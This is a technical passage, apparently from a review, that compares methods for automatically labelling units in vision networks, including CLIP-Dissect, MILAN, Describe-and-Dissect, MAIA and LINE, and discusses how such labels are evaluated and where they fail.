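SoftWPMI's advantage over WPMI probably comes partly from tolerating exceptions. In WPMI, one image with a probability near zero can ruin the score of a word that fits all the others, whereas in SoftWPMI the factor for the hundredth image can't fall below 0.03. SoftWPMI also gives more weight to the top images. When $p(t \mid x)$ is very small, as it is for most of 20,000 competing words, a small increase in that probability matters about 15 times as much for the first image as for the hundredth.

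These percentages are weak evidence about hidden layers, because training forces each unit of the last layer to respond to one nameable class, while a hidden unit may respond to something that no word describes.

CLIP-Dissect also gives every unit a name, however poor the match. To set a cut-off for the match, Oikarinen and Weng rated labels themselves on a scale from 0 to 1 and chose the lowest cut-off above which labels had an average rating of at least 0.75. By this standard, 69.7% of the units in a scene-trained ResNet-18 and 77.8% in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 are interpretable. The cut-off of 0.04 in network dissection was not based on human ratings.

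### Naming things that no image shows

Using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog units in ResNet-50's last layer and the right species for 22 of the 59 bird units. For example, it correctly labelled a unit for little blue herons using pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. Network dissection could not do this, because the IoU with a concept that appears in no image is always zero.

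This works because the unit and CLIP rank images that do not show the concept in a similar order. The method therefore depends less on the choice of photographs, but a label is no evidence that any image of the concept ever activated the unit. A reader who sees the label "heron" would need to check whether any of the images that activated the unit show a heron.

### The cost of ignoring location

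CLIP-Dissect averages each unit's activation map over positions, which discards information about where the unit is active. For example, the last activation maps of a ResNet-50 have 7×7 positions, so a unit with the value 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a unit with the value 1 everywhere. The first unit may respond to a small object and the second to the overall lighting.

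Using the highest value instead of the average would separate these two, but CLIP would still compare each word with the whole image. Oikarinen and Weng used the highest value when they examined the early layers of a ResNet-152, and several labels were still wrong:

- A first-layer unit that probably responds to stripes got the label "zebra".
- A unit that probably responds to blue got the label "underwater", a mistake that human annotators also made.
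- For a unit that responds to white backgrounds, the label missed the background entirely.

Network dissection would be less likely to confuse stripes with zebras, because a mask for "zebra" covers the whole animal, while a first-layer unit would mark only the edges of its stripes. It made similar errors in early layers, though, such as labelling a unit that responds to blue as "sky".

The FALCON method adds location to the CLIP approach by cropping each image to the region where the unit is active. It also finds similar images that do not activate the unit and uses them to rule out concepts. However, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that cropping favours small, local concepts over those that involve the whole image.

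### MILAN

CLIP-Dissect can only assign labels from its list, and a single word can't express "grass near animals". MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) generates short descriptions instead. David Bau and Antonio Torralba, who helped develop network dissection, were on the team that introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022).

MILAN represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. As in the 2020 version of network dissection, a position counts as active if its value is in the unit's top 1%. MILAN then searches for a description of what the regions have in common.

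Existing captions describe whole scenes in single images, so they were unsuitable for training. The researchers showed crowd workers the marked regions and asked for one sentence that summarised everything inside them. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, which included AlexNets, ResNets, image generators and a vision transformer. This produced some 60,000 descriptions, which cost about $4,800 at 8 cents each and took about 500 hours at roughly 30 seconds each.

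The researchers trained two models on these descriptions. The first is a captioning model that estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give the description $d$ for the set of image regions $E$. It runs the 15 images through a ResNet-101 and, at several layers, adds up the values inside the marked regions. The early layers provide information about colours and textures, and the late ones about objects. An LSTM then generates the description word by word. The second model was trained only on the text of the descriptions, and estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would give the description $d$ regardless of the unit.

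MILAN collects 50 descriptions with a high $p(d \mid E)$ and chooses the one that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. Subtracting the second term favours specific descriptions, because general ones suit many units. In this made-up example, the unit responds to grass near animals:

| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score with $\lambda = 0$ | Score with $\lambda = 0.2$ |
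|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.020 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −2.99 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.012 | 0.00001 | −4.42 | −2.12 |

People would describe these regions as "animals" more often than as "grass near animals", so "animals" scores higher if $\lambda$ is 0. But people also use "animals" for many other units, while they rarely use "grass near animals", so the more specific description scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.2.

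A larger $\lambda$ would favour rare descriptions more strongly, but it would also penalise common words such as "the" and produce clumsy sentences. The preference is moderate at 0.2, where a description half as likely as another for the given regions scores higher only if it is more than 32 times rarer overall. In the researchers' tests on four networks, the subtraction brought MILAN's descriptions closer to people's on all four, though only slightly on one.

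### Where MILAN goes wrong

One unit responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description misses the cupcakes. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar failure in a retrained version of MILAN, which described a unit that responds to roofs, pizza and other things as "Roofs and roofs". The paper's own version, which changes how the captioning model weighs the 15 images, described the same unit as "Pizza and roofs".

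MILAN's short descriptions may contribute to such omissions. For units from outside its training data, its descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while people's averaged 4.5 words and used 4,600 different words.

Other failures have different causes:

- For a unit that responds to brass instruments, among other things, MILAN produced "noodle dishes". The captioning model had learned from only some of the networks and mislabelled an unfamiliar pattern.
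- For a unit that responds to sea life, it gave the vague description "similar color patterns".
- For a unit that responds to the crowd at sports events, it wrote "athletes", although the marked regions showed the crowd.

The last error is surprising because MILAN uses the marked regions. It probably occurs because receptive fields in the late layers of the ResNet-101 are large, so even values inside the marked region carry information about the athletes next to it.

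Despite these errors, free-text descriptions are useful for searching a network. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on images, half of which had the class name written in the corner. On test images with random class names written on them, accuracy was only 58.8%. They searched MILAN's descriptions of 1,024 units for "text", "word" and "letter", found 300 matches, and removed the 13 that mattered least for ordinary images. Accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points. Removing units in the same way without using the descriptions gained less than one point, so the descriptions did identify units responsible for the mistakes.

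They also searched networks trained on photographs with blurred faces. They confirmed that 142 of the units whose descriptions mentioned faces or parts of faces responded to human faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original photographs. Blurring therefore reduced the number of face units but did not prevent them from forming. Both counts leave out any face units that MILAN described in other words.

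### Describe-and-Dissect

MILAN's captioning model learned from a fairly small dataset, and improving it requires more human descriptions. Bai and colleagues avoid this by combining general-purpose models that already exist. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, works as follows:

1. It adds crops of the most active regions to the set of images, then selects the images and crops with the highest average activation.
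2. BLIP, a captioning model, describes each of them separately.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, reads the captions and proposes five descriptions of what most of them have in common.
4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes ten new images for each description.
5. The network under examination processes these 50 images, and the method ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit.

For each description, the method takes its five best-ranked images and averages the squares of their ranks. If the images for "swimming shark" take ranks 1 to 5, the average is 11. If those for "fish" take ranks 6 to 10, it is 66. Squaring penalises a description whose images activate the unit inconsistently. Ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 give 86, which is worse than the 51 for ranks 5 to 9, although their ordinary average is better (6 rather than 7).

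The final score also depends on how closely the generated images resemble the original ones, as measured by CLIP. The best-ranked description gets a weight of 4 and the next a weight of 3, so the second can still get the higher final score if its similarity to the originals is more than a third higher.

Describe-and-Dissect tests its proposed descriptions on generated images, which CLIP-Dissect and MILAN don't do. If every shark in the original photographs swims in blue water, it is impossible to tell from captions whether the unit responds to the shark or the water. New images might separate the two, but only if the generator sometimes shows sharks without blue water. The generator also learned from photographs, so it may put sharks in blue water too. Describe-and-Dissect generates images only for its five proposed descriptions, so if none of them mentions water, the test can't show that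 water is the better description.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapt this approach to units that respond to several things. They crop the 20 most activating images, group the crops by appearance, and use CLIP to label each group. This should help with a unit for dog faces and cupcakes, since the two would fall into different groups. They then generate images for every label and discard labels whose images rarely activate the unit strongly. For one ResNet-18 unit, the labels "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" both came from images that strongly activated the unit, but images generated for the first had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for the second.

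### MAIA

To find out whether a unit responds to sharks or to water, a person could edit the shark out of a photograph and measure the unit's activation again. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, which automates experiments of this kind by giving a vision-language model tools for examining another network.

The process begins with a question such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?", an example from Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. The vision-language model, originally GPT-4V, then writes short programs that use the tools. These programs can retrieve the images that activate the unit most, generate new images from a description, edit existing images, and measure the unit's activation on the results. The model uses each result to choose the next experiment.

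Rott Shaham says in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* that existing methods "merely label or visualize data in a one-shot process". That description fits MILAN and CLIP-Dissect well. Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidate labels on new images, but it doesn't use the results to propose better ones.

Because MAIA is flexible, two runs on the same unit may involve different experiments, so a difference between two units' labels could reflect the choice of experiments more than a difference between the units. The model also has to decide when it has enough evidence. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses MAIA to label features, limits it to 25 rounds and then requires a conclusion. Its instructions to MAIA recommend small experiments of one to three new images or edits each.

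*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, which replaces GPT-4V with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lets the model's programs reuse results from earlier experiments.

### LINE

*LINE* also revises labels after each experiment but allows only one kind of experiment. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator illustrates it, and the unit's average activation on the images becomes the concept's score. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives only the concepts and their scores, not the images.

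1. To start the scoreboard, LINE measures the unit's activation on 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It takes the five class names with the highest scores and five random ones, and scores them again on generated images.
2. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. Its instructions include worked examples. In one, the high scores of "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian" lead to "polka dots".
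3. Stable Diffusion XL generates five realistic photographs of the concept, with varying camera angles and lighting.
4. The unit's average activation on these five images goes onto the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model proposes one more concept that summarises the top three.
6. The unit gets the name with the highest score.

The table shows the full search for one unit of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The starting scoreboard included "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35).

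| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" is not an ImageNet class, so the search found a much better label than any on the starting list. But three of the ten rounds repeated concepts already on the scoreboard, and no round after the third improved on "weightlifting".

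The search also never returned to the pool table, which had the highest score at the start. The unit may respond to both pool tables and weightlifting, in which case the final label is half right, like MILAN's for dog faces and cupcakes. *LINE* acknowledges that its search tends to follow a single path. It says "table-based exercise" captures what the two concepts have in common, but images of this concept activated the unit less than half as strongly as images of weightlifting. Two separate labels would describe the evidence better. Joining the top three concepts into one label raised the method's scores in most tests, but *LINE* keeps single labels as the default because combined ones can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

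### How much the search adds

Across the networks tested, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of units on average. The other 75% kept an ImageNet class name from the starting list. When *LINE* started from a random tenth of the class names, the language model supplied up to 58% of the labels, so the search partly made up for the shorter list.

With 20 rounds instead of 10, the best score rose quickly until about the fifth round, then steadily until the fifteenth, where it levelled off, so stopping after 10 would miss some better labels.

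Whether the new labels describe units better depends on the test. On generated images, the labels from the full search had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the best label on the starting list and 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. This AUC compares generated images of the label with ordinary photographs. The search maximises activation on generated images, so some improvement on this test is to be expected.

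The other test uses only real photographs. It correlates a unit's activation on each photograph with the photograph's similarity to the label, measured by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The average correlation was 0.047 with the full search and 0.045 with the starting list alone. The search finds labels whose images activate the unit more strongly, but there is little sign that these labels better predict the unit's activity on ordinary photographs.

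One reason may be that choosing the concept with the highest average activation favours narrow concepts. If a unit responds to all birds but slightly more to hens, "hen" scores higher than "bird". The same problem arose with the unit for pets, where testing only images of dogs could not show that "dog" was too narrow. Chance can also determine which of two concepts with similar scores is chosen, because each score comes from only five images. Running LINE again wouldn't reveal this, since it is set up to generate the same images for a concept each time.

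LINE also can't find a concept that its models fail to propose or draw. The image generator had trouble drawing "weighted axis", so the concept's low score is weak evidence about the unit. In another network, LINE chose the label "graduation attire" for one unit, but its images activated the unit less strongly than those from a competing method. According to *LINE*, this is probably because the unit's pattern is hard to describe and the starting concepts were unrelated to it. *LINE* also describes similar problems as likely with medical and satellite images, which general-purpose generators may not reproduce well.

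### What each method needs

INVERT, one of the methods that *LINE* uses for comparison, needs images with human labels but doesn't need outlines. It chooses the concept for which the unit's activation best separates images that have the label from images that don't, and it can combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not".

| Method | What it needs | Output | Uses location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | images with pixel masks | one concept from a fixed list | yes |
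| INVERT | images with labels | one concept or a logical combination | no |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP, a word list | one word from the list | no |
| MILAN | human descriptions to train its captioning model | a short description | yes |
| Describe-and-Dissect | a captioning model, a language model, an image generator, CLIP | a description | yes, through crops |
| MAIA | a vision-language model, an image generator and editor | a description and a label | yes, through activation maps |
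| LINE | a language model, an image generator, starting labels | a label of one to three words, with a scoreboard | no |

Using location does not always help. *LINE* suggests that crops are often confusing on their own, which leads to overly broad descriptions such as "various perched creatures" from Describe-and-Dissect. A mask avoids this because it marks the region without removing the rest of the image.

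The methods also differ greatly in speed. CLIP-Dissect labels 3,904 units in four minutes. LINE takes six to nine minutes per unit, so at about seven minutes each, the same units would take more than 18 days on one graphics card. In the LINE runs with a detailed breakdown, generating images took 88% of the time. For whole networks, it therefore makes sense to label every unit with CLIP-Dissect first and use LINE or MAIA only for the few units that matter to a particular question.

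## How free-text labels are tested

CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and LINE can give the same unit three different labels. IoU scores would show which label fits best, but they require masks that outline the concept in each image. Nobody has drawn such masks for concepts like a splash of water or a person lifting weights across tens of thousands of photographs. Researchers have therefore tested free-text labels in other ways, each of which can miss certain errors.

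### Output units with known names

The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, so the right label for each unit is the name of its class. Oikarinen and Weng used these units to compare CLIP-Dissect with network dissection on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Both methods used Broden's images and chose from its concepts, which include the names of 267 of the 365 classes. Of the 267 units for these classes, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 155 (58.05%) and network dissection to 117 (43.82%), even though only network dissection used Broden's labels for the images.

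Network dissection can gain little from masks in this test, though, because an output unit has one value per image instead of an activation map, so it can't mark part of an image. The result shows that CLIP-Dissect is good at recognising what whole images have in common, but it doesn't show how well CLIP-Dissect labels units that respond to small regions.

Broden lacks most of ImageNet's class names, so for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Oikarinen and Weng measured how close each label was in meaning to the class name. They turned both into vectors, once with CLIP's text network and once with a separate text model, and calculated the cosine similarity.

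| Method | Images | Possible labels | Similarity (CLIP) | Similarity (separate model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | free text | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 words | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.79 | 0.53 |

CLIP's text network might give higher scores to labels that CLIP helped to choose, but CLIP-Dissect also leads when the separate model does the scoring. Its CLIP score is 0.79, against 0.69 for network dissection, and falls to 0.74 when it is limited to either Broden's images or Broden's concepts. About half of its lead therefore depends on having more suitable images and words. CLIP-Dissect can use these because it needs no masks, which is a real advantage.

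A method that labels output units well may not label hidden units well, so Oikarinen and Weng also tested the last hidden layer of the ResNet-50. For each image, they found the unit that contributed most to the predicted class (its activation multiplied by its weight) and guessed the class whose name was closest to the unit's label. The guess was right for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.36% with network dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's. Random guessing would be right for 0.1%.

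So the hidden units' labels carry information about the class, and CLIP-Dissect's labels carry the most. But labels score better on this test when they resemble class names. For example, "wheel" is the right label for a unit that responds to wheels, but it is a poor basis for guessing the class "sports car".

The network's weights provide further evidence that CLIP-Dissect's labels for hidden units aren't arbitrary. Across all two million connections between the last hidden layer and the output, the higher the weight between two units, the more similar their labels tended to be. The correlation was 0.12, rising to 0.26 among the 50,000 highest weights.

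### Agreement with human descriptions

Hidden units have no official names, so *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* compares labels with descriptions written by crowd workers. The comparison uses BERTScore, a measure of text similarity based on a language model. For each network in the table, MILAN had learned only from descriptions of units in other networks. The last column shows how well the workers agreed with one another.

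| Network | Network dissection | MILAN | Between workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN's descriptions match the workers' descriptions more closely than those match each other, possibly because MILAN has learned the phrases that workers use most often. Network dissection's single words match them about as closely as a second worker's description does on the first network, and more closely on both ResNets. So a score of 0.24 doesn't mean its labels are bad. The measure depends on wording as well as meaning, and people describe the same unit in many ways.

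MILAN and the workers described the same 15 images per unit. If those images misrepresent what the unit responds to, a label can match the human description perfectly and still be wrong. The paper presents the comparison mainly as a sanity check on the models behind MILAN, not as direct evidence that its labels are reliable.

### Ratings of the top images

A more direct approach is to ask people whether a label fits. Oikarinen and Weng randomly selected 500 units, 50 from each of five layers in each of two ResNets. Two raters compared each CLIP-Dissect label with the ten images that activated the unit most, and answered "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0).

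The average score was 0.655, which Oikarinen and Weng describe as a good match for 65.5% of units. Since the score includes half points for "maybe", the share of clear yes votes must be lower. The average was about 0.8 in the first layer of both networks, but 0.41 in a later layer of the scene-trained ResNet-18. The raters gave the same answer for 68.4% of units and opposite answers for 2.4%.

In a larger study, crowd workers rated the labels from 1 to 5. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57 and randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, so CLIP-Dissect's improvement over random words was only 40% of the maximum possible.

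The raters saw only ten of about 113,000 images per unit. Oikarinen and Weng also looked further down the ranking for some of the most interpretable units. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the label, although colour labels fitted these images better.

This doesn't necessarily make the labels wrong. Each class makes up 0.1% of ImageNet's validation images, so even a perfect detector for one class would have other things in most of its top 1%. But a rating based on ten images can't distinguish such a detector from a unit that responds to only a few images of the class.

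### Generated images

To test a label on images that played no part in choosing it, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, used an image generator. Their method has three steps:

1. Stable Diffusion XL generates images of the label, typically 50.
2. The network processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, and each activation map is averaged into one number.
3. Two scores compare the activations.

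The first score is the AUC, here the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random control image. The second is the mean activation difference,

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_a}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average activation on the generated images, $\bar a$ the average on the control images and $s_a$ the standard deviation on the control images. An AUC of 0.5 or a MAD of 0 means that the label does no better than chance.

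Kopf and colleagues first checked the method on output units of four networks. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three labelling methods, not including network dissection, on 50 random units from a late hidden layer of each of six networks. The table shows the average AUC.

| Network | Training data | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
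|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four of the six networks and ties for the highest on a fifth, but it also chooses its labels by AUC, which may give it an advantage. CLIP-Dissect has the best MAD on five of the six. It is therefore unclear which of these two methods is better, but MILAN does far worse than either on both scores.

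MILAN's result is poor even though its labels agree well with human descriptions. Kopf and colleagues point out that it often produced labels such as "white areas", "nothing" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly draw. They argue that this is also a fault of the labels, because a good label should be understandable. That is a fair criticism of "nothing" and "similar patterns", but "white areas" is easy to understand and may be exactly right for some units.

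The same problem affects the comparison between layers. All the methods scored lower in the early layers of a ResNet-18, where units respond to simple patterns. The labels may be worse there, or the generator may be bad at drawing simple patterns without objects.

Like other tests that use only images that match the label, CoSy favours labels that are too narrow, such as "dog" for the unit that responds to all pets.

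### Which measures detect a bad label

A good measure should score the right label higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* applies two tests of this to 18 measures, using units whose concepts are known and a record of which images show each concept. The missing labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by removing the concept from a random half of the images marked with it. The extra labels test imitates one that is too broad by adding the concept to random images until twice as many are marked with it.

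In both cases, the score should fall. A measure passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The measure has to pass with real units and with simulated ones that match their concepts perfectly.

In this made-up example, a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and exactly those 10 show the concept.

| Measure | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many |
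|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that show the concept | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of the concept's images that are active | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row corresponds to ratings of top images, which can't show that a label is too broad. The 2014 study called this measure precision, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls it recall. The AUC hardly changes when half of the labels are missing, because the five images that lost their label are a tiny share of all the images without one. The drop would be larger for a more common concept.

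IoU passed both checks. Its score fell for 93.6% of real units when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra labels. CoSy's two scores fell too rarely to pass the check for missing labels. Its version of AUC fell for 52.8% of units and MAD for 59.8%.

Only four other measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines the first two rows of the table) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity passed even though it produced poor labels when Oikarinen and Weng tried it in CLIP-Dissect. The results probably differ because these checks use correct yes-or-no labels, while CLIP gives an image of a horse a fairly high similarity to "zebra".

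The paper also tests, mostly on output units, how consistently each measure ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scores highest at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for the share of active images that show the concept. IoU probably loses some accuracy because it reduces each activation to active or inactive.

The checks suggest that IoU is a sound way to compare labels, but they don't justify the 0.04 cut-off, because they test only whether the score falls when a label gets worse and don't establish how high it must be for the label to be good.

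To compute IoU or correlation for a free-text label, a person or a model must decide which photographs fit the label. SigLIP did this in LINE's test on real photographs. Its errors may partly explain the very low correlations in that test, but the results suggest that even labels with high scores on generated images predict little of a unit's activity on ordinary photographs.

### Sampling error and stability

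Even a good measure can favour the wrong label by chance if it uses too few images. Yan and colleagues calculated how far a score can be from its true value, meaning the value it would have with unlimited images of the same kind. For IoU with a list of $|C|$ concepts, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every concept at once, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of images that activate the unit, show the concept, or both.

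With Broden's 1,197 concepts, 1,000 images and a probability of 95%, the margin is 0.073, which is larger than the 0.04 cut-off. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 13,500 images. Expanding the list to 20,000 words would raise the margin only from 0.073 to 0.082. These are worst-case limits, so most errors should be smaller. The limits also treat each image as a single yes-or-no case, whereas network dissection counts pixels.

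AUC estimates are less precise for rare concepts. With the same total number of images, the margin of error for a concept that appears in 0.1% of them is about 9.5 times as wide as for one that appears in 10%.

Such a guarantee covers only errors due to the choice of images. It can show that a label is close to the best on the list, but even the best one may describe the unit poorly.

Yan and colleagues also tested CLIP-Dissect with the 100 random samples they used to measure the stability of network dissection's labels. The table shows how often a unit received its most common label.

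| Network | Network dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

Network dissection is more stable on ResNet-50, possibly because it uses location. But neither method is more stable on every network, and a stable label can still be wrong. For example, if a unit responds to all pets and the list lacks "pet", it could be labeled "dog" every time.

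Yan and colleagues propose giving each unit a set of candidate labels instead of a single one, adding its labels from most to least frequent until they cover 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list of concepts being tested and that its true score is clearly higher than every other concept's, which is hard to confirm for a hidden unit. In a test on ConvNeXt, the procedure added only about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time, because the network has to process each image only once.

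### Discarding labels that fail a test

Ji and colleagues use generated images to decide which labels to keep. For each label, they calculate an activation rate, the share of its generated images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. They then discard labels whose rate is below the average and recalculate the average for the rest.

On the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, the method's final average was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, 51.46% for Describe-and-Dissect, 46.10% for MILAN and 45.01% for network dissection. Without the verification step, its average was 72.87%, so verification accounts for about 13 percentage points of its 28-point lead over CLIP-Dissect.

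Part of this gain comes automatically from discarding labels with below-average activation rates. If four labels have rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, their average is 60%. Discarding the last two raises the average to 85%, although no label has improved. The method also leaves out units whose strongest activations don't stand out clearly from their typical ones, which makes the remaining units easier to label.

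On output units, where the correct names are known, the labels were only slightly closer to those names than CLIP-Dissect's were (similarity 0.791 versus 0.787). Discarding doubtful labels can still be worthwhile, because no label is often better than a misleading one. But a fair comparison would also report how many units each method leaves unlabelled, or discard the same share of labels from every method.

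Verification also depends on how well the generator can produce the kind of image the network was trained on. The activation rate was 84.40% for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and 75.45% for one trained on satellite images. CLIP-Dissect's rate also fell, from 56.90% to 43.16%.

### Units that respond to an absence

All these tests look for what activates a unit, but a unit can also depend on what is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. This only takes a negative weight. Suppose a unit computes

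$$\max(0,\; a - b)$$

where $a$ is high for features of a Border Collie and $b$ is high for the snout of a Leonberger, another breed. The unit's top images will show Border Collies and no Leonbergers, so a method that relies on them will choose the label "Border Collie". This label misses half of what the unit does. Generated images of Border Collies would also activate the unit, so CoSy would give the label a high score and Ji and colleagues' method would probably keep it.

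To test whether real networks have such units, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patches | Least activating patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
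| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG-19, the least activating patches lowered the average by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches. Some drop was expected, since the researchers chose the former for their low activation. But a patch that merely lacked the unit's preferred concept should have lowered the average no more than a random one, so the least activating patches must contain something that suppresses the unit.

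Some earlier methods can produce labels with "not", such as "water but not river". The "not" means only that the unit's active region doesn't overlap with the concept. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the excluded concepts, the activation in VGG-19 was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 for random patches on the same units.

Looking at the least activating images as well as the most activating ones can show what suppresses a unit. This has to use the unit's value before the ReLU, because afterwards an image that suppresses the unit looks the same as one that has no effect. In published ResNet-50 examples, features of similar breeds often suppressed units that were important for one dog breed. Someone still has to work out what the suppressing patches have in common.

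A network can rely on the absence of a feature, and overlooking this can hide a serious fault. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. They then applied a standard correction, which penalises the network for using the presence of a patch to classify a lesion as benign. The network still used the absence of a patch to classify lesions as malignant, and when they added patches to malignant lesions, it classified only 17% of them correctly. Penalising both uses of the patch raised this to 43%. Looking at the training images that most activated the "malignant" output would not have revealed the problem, because no malignant lesion in the training images had a patch.
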